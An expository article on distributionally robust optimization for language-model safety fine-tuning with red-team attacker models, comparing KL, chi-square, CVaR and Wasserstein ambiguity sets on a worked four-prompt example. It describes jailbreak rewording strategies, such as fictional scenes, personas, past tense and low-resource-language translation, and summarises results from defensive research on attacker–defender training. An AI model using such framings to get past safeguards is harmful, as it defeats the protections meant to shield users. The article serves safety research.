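# Which Prompt Distributions a Red-Team Attacker Stands For in Distributionally Robust Fine-Tuning

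## Training for the worst prompt distribution

After a language model learns to predict text, its developers train it further to help with ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. This second stage, safety fine-tuning, requires prompts and a way to score the model's answers. Developers can take the prompts from a fixed dataset that people have compiled, or they can have a second language model write them and reward it each time the first model fails. In the latter case, the first model is called the defender and the second is called the attacker.

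Either source amounts to a prompt distribution, which assigns a probability to every prompt that might come up. A defender that behaves well under one distribution can behave badly under another, and nobody knows at training time what mixture of prompts the finished model will receive. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO), a branch of mathematical optimization, handles this uncertainty by considering a set of distributions and looking for the decision that does best under the least favourable of them. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) credit the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a newsvendor ordering stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

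Training against an attacker resembles distributionally robust optimization (DRO), except that nobody explicitly specifies the set of distributions. The set follows from the attacker's initial model, the rewards and penalties in its training, and the text it can produce.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

The defender has parameters $\theta$, and its loss on a prompt $x$ is $\ell_\theta(x)$, which measures how badly it does on $x$, averaged over the answers it might give. The loss might be the probability that the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

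Ordinary training starts from a nominal distribution $p$, such as a training set or a log of user prompts, and minimises the average loss under it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,[\ell_\theta(x)].$$

DRO replaces the single distribution $p$ with an ambiguity set $\mathcal{Q}$ (many papers say "uncertainty set") and minimises the largest expected loss that any member of the set produces:

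$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\,[\ell_\theta(x)].$$

For a fixed defender, the inner maximisation finds the distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ on which that defender does worst. Kuhn and colleagues call this step "nature's subproblem". The outer minimisation then adjusts the defender to lower that worst-case value. As the defender changes, a different distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ may become the worst one.

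The difference between the two objectives depends on $\mathcal{Q}$. They are the same if $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only $p$. If it contains every distribution over some list of prompts, the maximum puts all its weight on the single worst prompt, and the problem becomes classical robust optimization. Kuhn and colleagues think that approach tends to be too cautious because it treats every possibility alike. The useful sets lie between these extremes, and most are neighbourhoods of $p$ with an adjustable radius.

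The order of "min" and "max" also reflects the order of events. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares DRO with the older field of robust statistics, where outliers and measurement errors enter the data before the statistician begins work. In DRO, the modeller commits to a decision before the distribution shifts, perhaps because malicious actors manipulate it. This is the situation of a developer who releases a model and then meets people trying to jailbreak it, or find wordings that get past its safety training.

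If training ends with a worst-case loss of 0.2, the expected loss is at most 0.2 under every distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$, because the worst-case loss is the maximum over that set. The developer doesn't need to know which of these distributions the model will face. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, says this guarantee is useful only if the set covers the test distributions that matter and is not so pessimistic that no model could do well on all of it. In a yes-or-no classification task, a set fails the second condition completely if it contains both the original distribution and a version with every label reversed, since no single model can do well on both.

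The bound does not apply to distributions outside $\mathcal{Q}$. The defender may still do well on them, since neural networks often generalise past their training data, but this has to be tested experimentally.

### Likelihood ratio, support and KL divergence

To say how far a distribution $q$ lies from $p$, one can compare the probabilities they give to the same prompt. The likelihood ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ states how many times more probable $x$ is under $q$ than under $p$. Multiplying each prompt's loss by its ratio turns an average under $p$ into an average under $q$:

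$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\ell_\theta(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell_\theta(x)\right].$$

So choosing $q$ is equivalent to choosing weights for the prompts already in $p$. The identity holds only if the support of $q$ (the set of prompts to which $q$ gives positive probability) lies inside the support of $p$, because no weight, however large, can add a prompt whose probability under $p$ is zero.

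The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence condenses the ratios into one number, the average under $q$ of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal, and it grows as $q$ concentrates on prompts that are rare under $p$. If $q$ gives any probability, even one in a million, to a prompt outside the support of $p$, the divergence is infinite.

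### One round against an attacker

A round of attacker-based fine-tuning begins with a seed request from a dataset. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Microsoft that takes its harmful seeds from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful instructions. The attacker rewrites the seed as a new prompt with the same goal, for instance by placing the request inside a fictional scene. The defender answers the new prompt, and a third model, the judge, scores the answer between 0 and 1 according to how far it satisfies the harmful request. The attacker's reward rises with this score $\mathcal{A}$, and the defender's reward on the same exchange is $1-\mathcal{A}$. Reinforcement learning then makes the outputs that earned more reward more likely.

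*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trains the attacker and defender in turns. During the attacker's turn, the defender stays frozen. The attacker writes a group of rewrites of one seed, the defender answers each, and the attacker shifts towards the rewrites that score above the group's average. During the defender's turn, the attacker stays frozen and supplies one rewrite. The defender writes a group of answers to it and shifts towards those that score above the group's average.

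If all the seeds were harmful, a defender could win every round by refusing everything, so researchers usually mix in harmless ones. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has a single model play both attacker and defender. The attacker also rewrites harmless seeds to look suspicious, and earns reward if the defender refuses them. The loss in such a game therefore covers both harmful compliance and needless refusal.

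Alternating between attacker and defender updates resembles the min-max optimisation in DRO. Let $q_\phi$ be the distribution of prompts that an attacker with parameters $\phi$ produces. While the defender is frozen, the attacker's updates change $\phi$ to raise the expected loss under $q_\phi$, searching for a bad distribution as in the inner maximisation. The attacker is then frozen, and the defender's updates lower the expected loss under the distribution the attacker has found, as in the outer minimisation. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) describes robust training of language models in these terms, but notes that in practice an attack only approximates the inner step.

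Suppose the attacker can raise the expected loss to at most 0.2, but another distribution in the set would raise it to 0.6. Then 0.2 is only a lower bound on the worst-case expected loss, and a guarantee requires an upper bound.

The match between a red-team attacker and the worst prompt distribution is loose in two further ways. First, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that the attacker's reward should not simply be the defender's loss. That reward would make the attacker's task too easy, because it could succeed by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They instead reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful seed or deflects a harmless one (gives a safe answer that steers away from the request), and a judge rules out rewrites that change the seed's meaning.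 This reward is close to the defender's loss but not equal to it, so the distribution the attacker finds is worst by a slightly different measure. Second, all four systems penalise the attacker for drifting from the model it started as, which strongly affects which distributions it can reach.

Liu and colleagues write their game with the attacker's choice on the outside and the defender's on the inside, which reverses the order in the DRO formula. Von Neumann's minimax theorem would make the two orders equivalent if each side could adopt any policy, but no such theorem applies to two neural networks of limited flexibility.

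### An example with four prompts

A small example shows how much the choice of set matters. Suppose there are only four prompts, all asking for the same harmful thing, and the loss is the probability that the current defender complies.

| Prompt | Wording | Probability under $p$ | Loss | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Plain request | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| B | Role-play rewording | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.027 |
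| C | Rare rewording | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| D | Translation of A, absent from the data | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The average loss is 0.081, which looks low even though the defender nearly always complies with C and always complies with D. Average-loss training puts little weight on C, because removing C's loss would lower the average by only 0.009, the same as cutting the loss on A from 0.05 to 0.04. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the same weakness in adversarial training that averages over its attacks, which gives too little weight to rare examples with high losses, though they are often the most informative failures.

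A set that allows $q$ to give more probability to prompts already in the data would make C matter. For example, one such distribution makes C ten times as common, at 0.10, and shrinks A and B in proportion, to about 0.818 and 0.082. Its expected loss is 0.155, of which C contributes 0.09. Under this distribution, repairing C reduces expected loss about eleven times as much as the small improvement on A does. The KL divergence from $p$ is about 0.144, so the set of all distributions within a KL radius of 0.145 contains this one, and the worst-case expected loss over that set is at least 0.155.

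Moving one prompt in a hundred from A to D raises the expected loss from 0.081 to 0.0905. This change is far smaller than the tenfold increase in C, but its KL divergence from $p$ is infinite, so no finite KL radius includes it. A defender could reach a worst-case loss near zero over every reweighting of A, B and C and still comply with D every time.

D can affect training only if the set includes distributions over text that is not in the data. A developer who already suspects translations can add a distribution of translated prompts by hand. Michel discusses sets of this sort, which consist of a few named domains, and notes that specifying them in advance takes considerable expertise. A developer without that foresight can let the adversary alter the prompts themselves. Blanchet and colleagues contrast an adversary that reweights samples with one that moves them, subject to a penalty that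 depends on the distance. The second adversary can reach D if the chosen distance puts a translation close to its original. A third option is to use an attacker model, which covers D only if it writes translations.

Prompts like D are realistic. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that a model can refuse an elaborately optimised attack and still comply when somebody puts the same request in the past tense or translates it into a language with little training data. They separate two sources of error in adversarial training. The training data may cover the real distribution of prompts poorly, and the search may fail to find the worst change to a given prompt. In their view, researchers have worked hard on the search but neglected coverage, and these simple rewordings expose the gaps in coverage.

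*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to the toy example. The attacker started without jailbreak templates and learned in training to use fictional scenes, personas and similar framings. The researchers fine-tuned a defender against the attacker's successful rewrites, then tested it on five kinds of attack it had not seen, using a harm score from 0 to 1 that counts a refusal as 0. On the four kinds that reword a request, the score fell by 20 to 75 per cent. On the fifth, translation into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, the score fell from 0.091 to 0.079 on one benchmark but rose from 0.040 to 0.115 on the other, where refusals dropped from 92 to 77 per cent. The rise deserves little weight, because the test used only a hundred requests per benchmark and one base model, and scores were low throughout. The lack of a clear improvement on translation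 matters more, given how much the same training helped against rewordings.

The choice of training prompts also mattered among the rewordings. When Markasserithodi and colleagues repeated the procedure with prompts from PAIR, an existing attack method, instead of their own attacker's, the average reduction over all five kinds fell from 43.2 to 28.6 per cent. The PAIR-trained defender did well against PAIR but much less well against attacks that work differently.

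## Reweighting existing prompts: f-divergence balls

Prompt C in the four-prompt example was already in the data and needed only a larger weight to matter in training. An f-divergence ball is an ambiguity set for this situation. It leaves the prompts of $p$ unchanged and contains every reweighting of them, up to a limit on how far the weights may move.

### How the ball measures distance

Write $r(x)=q(x)/p(x)$ for the likelihood ratio, and choose a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. The f-divergence of $q$ from $p$ is the average of $f(r)$ under $p$:

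$$D_f(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[f(r(x))\big].$$

If $q=p$, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. Since $f$ is convex and the ratios average to 1 under $p$, the divergence is never negative. The choice of $f$ determines how much each departure from 1 adds to the divergence. The formula gives the KL divergence when $f(r)=r\log r$, the Pearson chi-square divergence when $f(r)=(r-1)^2$, and the total variation distance when $f(r)=\tfrac12|r-1|$. Total variation is the share of probability that has to move to turn $p$ into $q$.

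The ball of radius $\kappa$ around $p$ contains every $q$ with $D_f(q\,\|\,p)\le\kappa$. Blanchet and colleagues also define the divergence as infinite if $q$ gives any probability to something outside the support of $p$. KL and chi-square already have this property because $f$ grows faster than the ratio $q/p$, but total variation needs the added condition. Moving one prompt in a hundred from A to the unseen translation D changes the plain distance by only 0.01, so without the condition the ball could include distributions that contain D.

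### The worst distribution in a KL ball

Fix the defender and drop $\theta$ from the notation. The inner problem is to maximise $\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]$ over all $q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\le\kappa$. The usual first step is to put a price $\tau\ge 0$ on the divergence, which gives the Lagrangian

$$L(q,\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{q}[\ell]-\tau\big(\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-\kappa\big).$$

Inside the ball the bracket is zero or negative, so $L(q,\tau)$ is at least $\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]$. Maximising $L$ over all distributions therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss for every $\tau$, and minimising over $\tau$ gives the tightest one. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) show in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* that this tightest bound is exact in the finite case. This follows from strong duality, which holds because the objective is linear in $q$, the ball is convex, and $p$ lies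 strictly inside it for any positive radius.

The maximisation over $q$ at a fixed $\tau>0$ has a closed form. Define the exponentially tilted distribution

$$q_\tau(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{\ell(x)/\tau}}{Z_\tau},\qquad Z_\tau=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[e^{\ell(x)/\tau}\big].$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $\ell(x)=\tau\log\frac{q_\tau(x)}{p(x)}+\tau\log Z_\tau$ on the support of $p$. Substituting this for $\ell$ in the penalised objective, most terms combine into a single divergence:

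$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\tau\log Z_\tau-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\tau).$$

Only the last term depends on $q$. It is zero when $q=q_\tau$ and negative otherwise, so the tilted distribution is the unique maximiser and the maximum is $\tau\log Z_\tau$. Putting $\tau\kappa$ back gives the dual, often called the log-sum-exp form:

$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)\le\kappa}\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]=\inf_{\tau>0}\Big\{\tau\kappa+\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[e^{\ell(x)/\tau}\big]\Big\}.$$

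The search over distributions is now a search over one number, however many prompts there are. The derivative of the right-hand side with respect to the temperature $\tau$ is $\kappa-\mathrm{KL}(q_\tau\,\|\,p)$, so at the minimum the tilted distribution lies on the surface of the ball, and each radius (up to a maximum) has its own temperature. If one prompt's loss exceeds another's by $\tau$, tilting multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by $e$, about 2.7.

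Blanchet and colleagues note that the gradient of the defender's worst-case loss is the average of the per-prompt gradients under the worst-case weights. Training on a KL ball thus looks like normal training, except that high-loss prompts count for more and the weights change as the losses do.

### The four prompts again

At $\tau=0.2$ the factors $e^{\ell/\tau}$ for A, B and C are 1.28, 4.48 and 90.0. Multiplying by the original probabilities gives 1.156, 0.403 and 0.900, which sum to 2.459. Dividing by the sum gives the weights 0.47, 0.16 and 0.37. D has a larger factor, 148, but its original probability is zero, so its weight is zero too. The expected loss under this distribution is 0.40 and its KL divergence from $p$ is 1.11 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The dual gives the same value, $0.2\times1.11+0.2\times\ln 2.459=0.40$.

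| Temperature τ | A | B | C | D | Expected loss | KL from p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no tilt | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.081 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.126 | 0.053 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.402 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.872 | 4.29 |
| towards 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.900 | 4.61 |

The hand-picked distribution that made C ten times as common had a loss of 0.155 at a divergence of 0.144. The worst-case distribution within a radius of 0.145 has a slightly higher loss, about 0.164. It raises C's probability only to 0.09 and uses the rest of the allowed divergence to raise B's, which the hand-picked distribution had lowered along with A's.

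As $\tau$ falls to zero, all the probability goes to C, the loss reaches 0.90, and the divergence reaches $\ln 100\approx4.61$, since C had probability one in a hundred. Enlarging the ball beyond that point doesn't change the worst case, so even at a radius of 500, D, the only prompt on which the defender always fails, has weight zero.

### Other ways to weight the tail

With the chi-square ball the weights are linear in the loss instead of exponential. If $\bar\ell$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the loss under $p$, Jin and colleagues show that the worst-case ratio and the resulting loss are

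$$r(x)=1+\sqrt{\kappa}\,\frac{\ell(x)-\bar\ell}{\sigma},\qquad \max_q\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]=\bar\ell+\sqrt{\kappa}\,\sigma,$$

as long as no ratio comes out negative. (In the example this holds up to a radius of about 12.4.) Training on this ball amounts to minimising the average loss plus a multiple of its spread.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) caps the likelihood ratio itself. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, define it at level $\alpha$ as the largest average loss that any weights can produce when no example may count more than $1/\alpha$ times its original share. The worst-case weights give prompts the maximum weight in descending order of loss until the probability runs out, and give the rest zero. CVaR is therefore the average loss on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data. It also fits the general template, with an $f$ that is zero up to $1/\alpha$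 and infinite above it.

The three radii are in different units, so a fair comparison requires choosing each one to give the same worst-case loss on the four prompts, 0.40.

| Set | A | B | C | Largest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, κ = 1.11 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 37 |
| Chi-square, κ = 8.7 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 23 |
| CVaR, α = 0.059 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 17 |

Under the KL ball, C accounts for 0.33 of the total loss of 0.40, so the defender's updates mostly go toward repairing C. Under CVaR, B accounts for 0.25 and C for only 0.15. A developer who fears rare prompts with near-certain failure has a reason to prefer KL's exponential tilt. CVaR's cap limits how much any single prompt can count, which is a reason to prefer it when the labels on rare prompts are in doubt.

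For small radii, the choice between KL and chi-square hardly matters. Blanchet and colleagues give a general expansion for smooth $f$: the worst-case loss is the average plus $\sqrt{2\kappa\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)/f''(1)}$, with an error of order $\kappa$. At $\tau=1$ in the first table, where the KL radius is 0.009, this approximation gives 0.095, and the exact value is 0.097. The sets differ in how they treat the tail, which has little weight in any of them at small radii.

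### Why a ball around a dataset stays inside the dataset

In practice $p$ is usually a file of $n$ prompts, each with probability $1/n$. Every member of the ball is then a list of $n$ weights. The most extreme reweighting puts all the weight on one prompt and has KL divergence $\ln n$ from $p$, about 9.2 for a file of 10,000 prompts. A ball of that radius contains every possible reweighting, so the worst-case loss is the highest loss in the file.

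The ball could instead be centred on the distribution of all user prompts, from which the file is only a sample. A translation like D has some small probability in that distribution, so D could become common within the ball. But the developer can't train on this ball directly. If one user prompt in a million is such a translation, a sample of 10,000 has about a one per cent chance of containing one, and if it contains none, reweighting the sample can't add one.

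Reversing the divergence to $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ loosens this restriction a little, because it stays finite when $q$ adds new outcomes. Wang, Glynn and Ye (2014), in *Likelihood Robust Optimization for Data-driven Problems*, use a set of this kind, containing every $q$ under which the likelihood of the observed data is at least a chosen threshold. Such a $q$ can give probability to an outcome that never occurred in the data, provided the outcome is on a list of possible outcomes drawn up beforehand. Wang and colleagues stress that a different list gives a different set and a different decision, and they tell the decision maker to choose a list that reflects plausible outcomes. That may be manageable for stock returns, but for jailbreaks it means writing down the attacks in advance, or at least having something that can generate them.

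### Distributions too hard to learn

Michel's warning about sets too pessimistic for any model applies to wide f-divergence balls. Reweighting favors prompts with high loss, even when the loss is high because the label is wrong. Suppose a dataset marks a harmless chemistry question as harmful. A defender that sensibly answers it has a loss near 1, and at $\tau=0.2$ the tilt gives that question about 148 times the weight of a prompt with zero loss. Training then pushes the defender strongly toward refusing ordinary chemistry questions. Wrong labels are also a concern for the preference-based methods below, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists systematically wrong preference labels among the limits of robust training on human comparisons.

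The objection is weaker for reweighting than for some other sets. If each prompt has one right kind of answer, changing the weights never asks the model for opposite answers to the same prompt, so a flexible enough model could in principle do well on every distribution in the ball. Label noise and limited capacity remain problems. A smaller radius reduces the damage from both, and a cap on the weights, like CVaR's, bounds the influence of one bad label. Another remedy is to restrict which reweightings the set allows. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) does this by using a trained generative model to supply the likelihood ratios.

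Very flexible models pose a different problem for reweighting. Zhai and colleagues cite an earlier finding that when a network reaches zero error on every training example, its average and worst-case losses on that data are both zero. Reweighting the examples then leaves the loss at zero, however the network performs on new prompts.

### When the robust optimum is the ordinary one

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, raised a more surprising difficulty with the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With only two possible losses, the worst reweighting multiplies all the wrong examples by one factor and all the right ones by another. The worst-case loss therefore depends only on the ordinary error rate, not on which examples are wrong, and it rises with that rate until it reaches 1.

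For instance, within a KL radius of 0.5, a classifier with 10 per cent errors has a worst-case error of about 50 per cent, and one with 20 per cent errors has about 66 per cent. These figures are the same whether the errors fall on one rare group of users or are spread evenly. Minimizing worst-case error therefore selects the same classifier as minimizing average error. Zhai and colleagues prove the same result for CVaR with an explicit formula, in which the worst-case loss is the smaller of 1 and the error rate divided by $\alpha$.

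Hu and colleagues proved two results that limit how much the ball can help when developers train classifiers on smooth substitutes for the 0–1 loss, such as cross-entropy. If the model class contains every function and $p$ is known exactly, then for the common substitute losses at least one robust solution makes the same predictions as the best classifier for $p$. With finite data and an ordinary model that outputs a single number, any point where robust training settles is also one where average-loss training could settle with a steeper loss function, meaning one more sensitive to outliers. The first result needs strong assumptions. The second covers neural networks, but it shows only that robust training is equivalent to average-loss training with some other loss, which may still lead to a different classifier.

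Their experiments suggest that the difference is often for the worse. They trained linear classifiers on eight datasets with a KL ball of radius 0.5, then measured the error under the worst-case change in class frequencies. Compared with average-loss training, training with the ball raised ordinary error on all eight datasets and lowered worst-case error on only two.

The same paper's remedy is to sort the data into groups and let the set reweight only whole groups. The worst reweighting can then no longer put extra weight on the mistakes alone. On a letter-recognition dataset, with the classes as groups, this cut the worst-case error from 36.6 to 22.5 per cent but raised the ordinary error from 14.3 to 19.3 per cent. For prompts, the groups could be kinds of harm or styles of attack. If B and C formed a group of rewordings, the worst-case loss in the four-prompt example could never exceed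 0.36, the average over that group, because C could not gain weight without B. However, somebody has to choose the groups, and D still belongs to none of them.

Zhai and colleagues answer the objection differently, by randomizing the model. The proof requires the loss on each example to be either 0 or 1, but a randomized model's expected loss can fall in between. They imagine five classifiers, each 90 per cent accurate, no two of which are wrong on the same example. Each has a CVaR of 1 at $\alpha=0.1$, since its errors fill the worst tenth of the data. A model that picks one of the five at random for each example has the same accuracy and a CVaR of 0.2.

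A language model that samples its answers is in a similar position. The loss in the four-prompt example is a probability of complying, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1. A defender that complied with A, B and C with probability 0.081 each would have the same average loss as the current one, but its worst-case loss would be 0.081 at every radius, while the current defender's rises to 0.90. So f-divergence balls can still be useful for safety fine-tuning despite the result. The result does apply if the developer always takes the model's single most likely answer and a judge marks it harmful or harmless. A reweighted attack success rate then ranks defenders exactly as the plain rate does, except that defenders tie once their worst case reaches 1.

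### Distributionally robust RLHF

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) applies a total-variation ball to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of fitting language models to human preferences. In RLHF, people compare two answers to a prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers with a high predicted reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

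The paper's stated aim is to handle shifts in prompts, but for the reward model and DPO, the ball contains distributions over triples of a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. Reweighting these triples is the same as reweighting prompts with their answers attached if each prompt occurs once in the data, but if a prompt occurs several times, it can also change the relative weights of that prompt's comparisons. The ball is over prompts alone only in the reinforcement learning step, where the current language model writes new answers.

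In all three cases, the computation works one minibatch at a time and creates no new prompts. A solver finds the least favourable weights within the chosen distance of equal weights, and the update applies those weights to the gradients.

Mandal and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma-2B, a small open model, on 400,000 comparisons. They tested the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The accuracies below are percentages.

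| Radius | Safety | Reasoning | Average of all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| 0.1 | 80.8 | 68.9 | 72.7 |
| 0.2 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| 0.4 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 |
| 1.0 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 |

At radius 0.2, the average rises by about one standard error. Reasoning improves more, by 4.6 points with standard errors of 1.6 to 1.8, and safety does not change. The collapse at wide radii is much clearer than any of the gains. At radius 1 the constraint no longer binds, so each update can follow the single highest-loss comparison in its minibatch, and the resulting reward model does worse than a coin toss. This would be expected if many of the hardest examples are mislabelled or unlearnable, though unstable optimisation could also cause it.

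The step with a ball over prompts used 5,000 training examples. At radius 0.1, accuracy rose from 66.9 to 68.1 per cent on HHH Alignment, a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and from 59.9 to 61.6 per cent on MT-Bench, another unseen dataset. At the other radii, the MT-Bench score was slightly lower than with standard training. Each run also used a reward model trained with the same radius, so the effect of reweighting prompts cannot be separated from that of the different reward.

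Robust DPO did better, rising from 61.1 to 64.4 per cent on MT-Bench at radius 0.4. It also improved on held-out data from the training source, from 60.9 to 64.5 per cent at radius 1, which is odd because the method should sacrifice some average performance for worst-case performance. Extra weight on difficult comparisons may simply have made training more effective. None of these experiments included an attack on the trained model, so they provide evidence about moderate changes of dataset but little about jailbreaks.

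The unit of reweighting can be smaller than a prompt. Jin and colleagues cut each of the model's answers into segments at points where it was unsure of the next word, and put KL and chi-square balls over the segments. Adding the balls raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 and by up to 2.7 points on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, and lengthened training by about 17 per cent. On HumanEval, another programming benchmark, the KL version scored 2.4 points lower than training without the balls. The method guards against hard passages in the model's own answers and leaves the distribution of prompts fixed.

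*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) builds two versions of robust DPO over preference data, one with a KL ball and one with a Wasserstein ball. The KL version can only reweight recorded comparisons, while the Wasserstein version can also replace them with nearby ones outside the dataset.

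## Moving prompts to new text: Wasserstein balls

An f-divergence doesn't depend on how similar two prompts are. Prompt D (the unseen translation) and a string of random letters both have probability zero under $p$, so every f-divergence ball excludes both. The Wasserstein distance accounts for similarity by measuring how far probability must move to turn $p$ into $q$, so moving a given amount of probability to a similar but unrecorded prompt adds little to the distance.

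### The cheapest way to turn one distribution into another

The definition starts from a ground cost $c(x,x')$, the price of turning prompt $x$ into prompt $x'$, which is zero when the prompt stays as it is. A transport plan $\pi(x,x')$ states how much probability goes from each $x$ to each $x'$. The amounts leaving $x$ must add up to $p(x)$, and the amounts arriving at $x'$ must add up to $q(x')$. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

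$$W_c(p,q)=\min_{\pi}\sum_{x,x'}\pi(x,x')\,c(x,x').$$

If the cost is a distance $d$ raised to a power $m$, the $m$-th root of the minimum is the Wasserstein distance of order $m$, written $W_m$. The first-order distance $W_1$ is the average distance that probability travels. The infinite-order distance $W_\infty$ is instead the length of the longest single move, under the plan that makes this longest move as short as possible.

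A Wasserstein ball of radius $\kappa$ contains every $q$ within Wasserstein distance $\kappa$ of $p$. Suppose A and its translation D are at distance 1, and every other pair among the four prompts is at distance 2. Moving one prompt in a hundred from A to D gives a $q$ at first-order Wasserstein distance 0.01 from $p$, although the KL divergence for the same change was infinite.

We can find the worst distribution in a first-order ball of radius 0.1 by comparing how much loss each move adds per unit of distance. Moving probability from A to D adds $0.95$ per unit. The next best moves are A to C, at $0.85/2=0.425$, and B to D, at $0.70/2=0.35$. The adversary therefore uses its whole budget to move 0.1 of the probability from A to D, which raises the expected loss from 0.081 to 0.176. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright,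 2021) uses the same greedy method for classification errors on a finite dataset, where the inner problem is a fractional knapsack, solved by filling a limited budget with the best value per unit first.

### The dual and the fixed-price version

As with the KL ball, a price turns the search over distributions into a search over one number. Let $\gamma$ be the price per unit of transport cost, and define the adjusted loss

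$$\ell_\gamma(x)=\max_{x'}\big\{\ell(x')-\gamma\,c(x,x')\big\},$$

which is the most the adversary can gain by rewriting $x$ after paying for the move. Take any plan with total cost at most $\kappa$. Its expected loss is at most $\gamma\kappa$ plus the average of $\ell(x')-\gamma c(x,x')$ over the plan, and that average can't exceed $\mathbb{E}_p[\ell_\gamma]$. Every price therefore gives an upper bound. The lowest one is exact under mild conditions, which Birrell and Shen (2026) set out in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*:

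$$\max_{W_c(p,q)\le\kappa}\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]=\inf_{\gamma>0}\big\{\gamma\kappa+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\ell_\gamma(x)]\big\}.$$

In the example, the best penalty is 0.95. The adversary then gains nothing by moving A, so the adjusted losses equal the original ones and the bound is $0.95\times0.1+0.081=0.176$, as before.

Training on this formula means searching for the right price while the defender keeps changing. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, give up the prescribed radius and fix the price instead:

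$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[\max_{x'}\big\{\ell_\theta(x')-\gamma\,c(x,x')\big\}\Big].$$

The inner problem now splits into a separate search for each training input. If the loss is smooth in the input, and the penalty for moving the input is strongly convex and weighted heavily enough, each search has a single peak that gradient ascent can find. A heavy weight gives little robustness, so the method is efficient only for modest perturbations.

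The radius that a fixed penalty produces is hard to predict. Bai, He and colleagues (2025) note in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* that a fixed penalty may be optimal for some radius but need not be near optimal for the radius a developer had in mind. The four prompts show an extreme case. The adversary moves nothing at any penalty above 0.95, and it turns all of A into D at any penalty between 0.35 and 0.95, which corresponds to a radius of 0.9 and a loss of 0.936. No penalty singles out the distribution at radius 0.1, because at exactly 0.95 the adversary does equally well however much of A it moves. In a KL ball, lowering the temperature shifted the weights gradually, without such jumps.

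### A fixed budget for every input

People working on image classifiers used a related method before they described it in terms of distributions. A tiny alteration, often invisible to a person, can make a classifier mislabel a picture. Adversarial training replaces each training picture $x$ with the worst version that a search finds within a fixed distance $\varepsilon$, and trains the model on that version:

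$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\ell_\theta(x')\Big].$$

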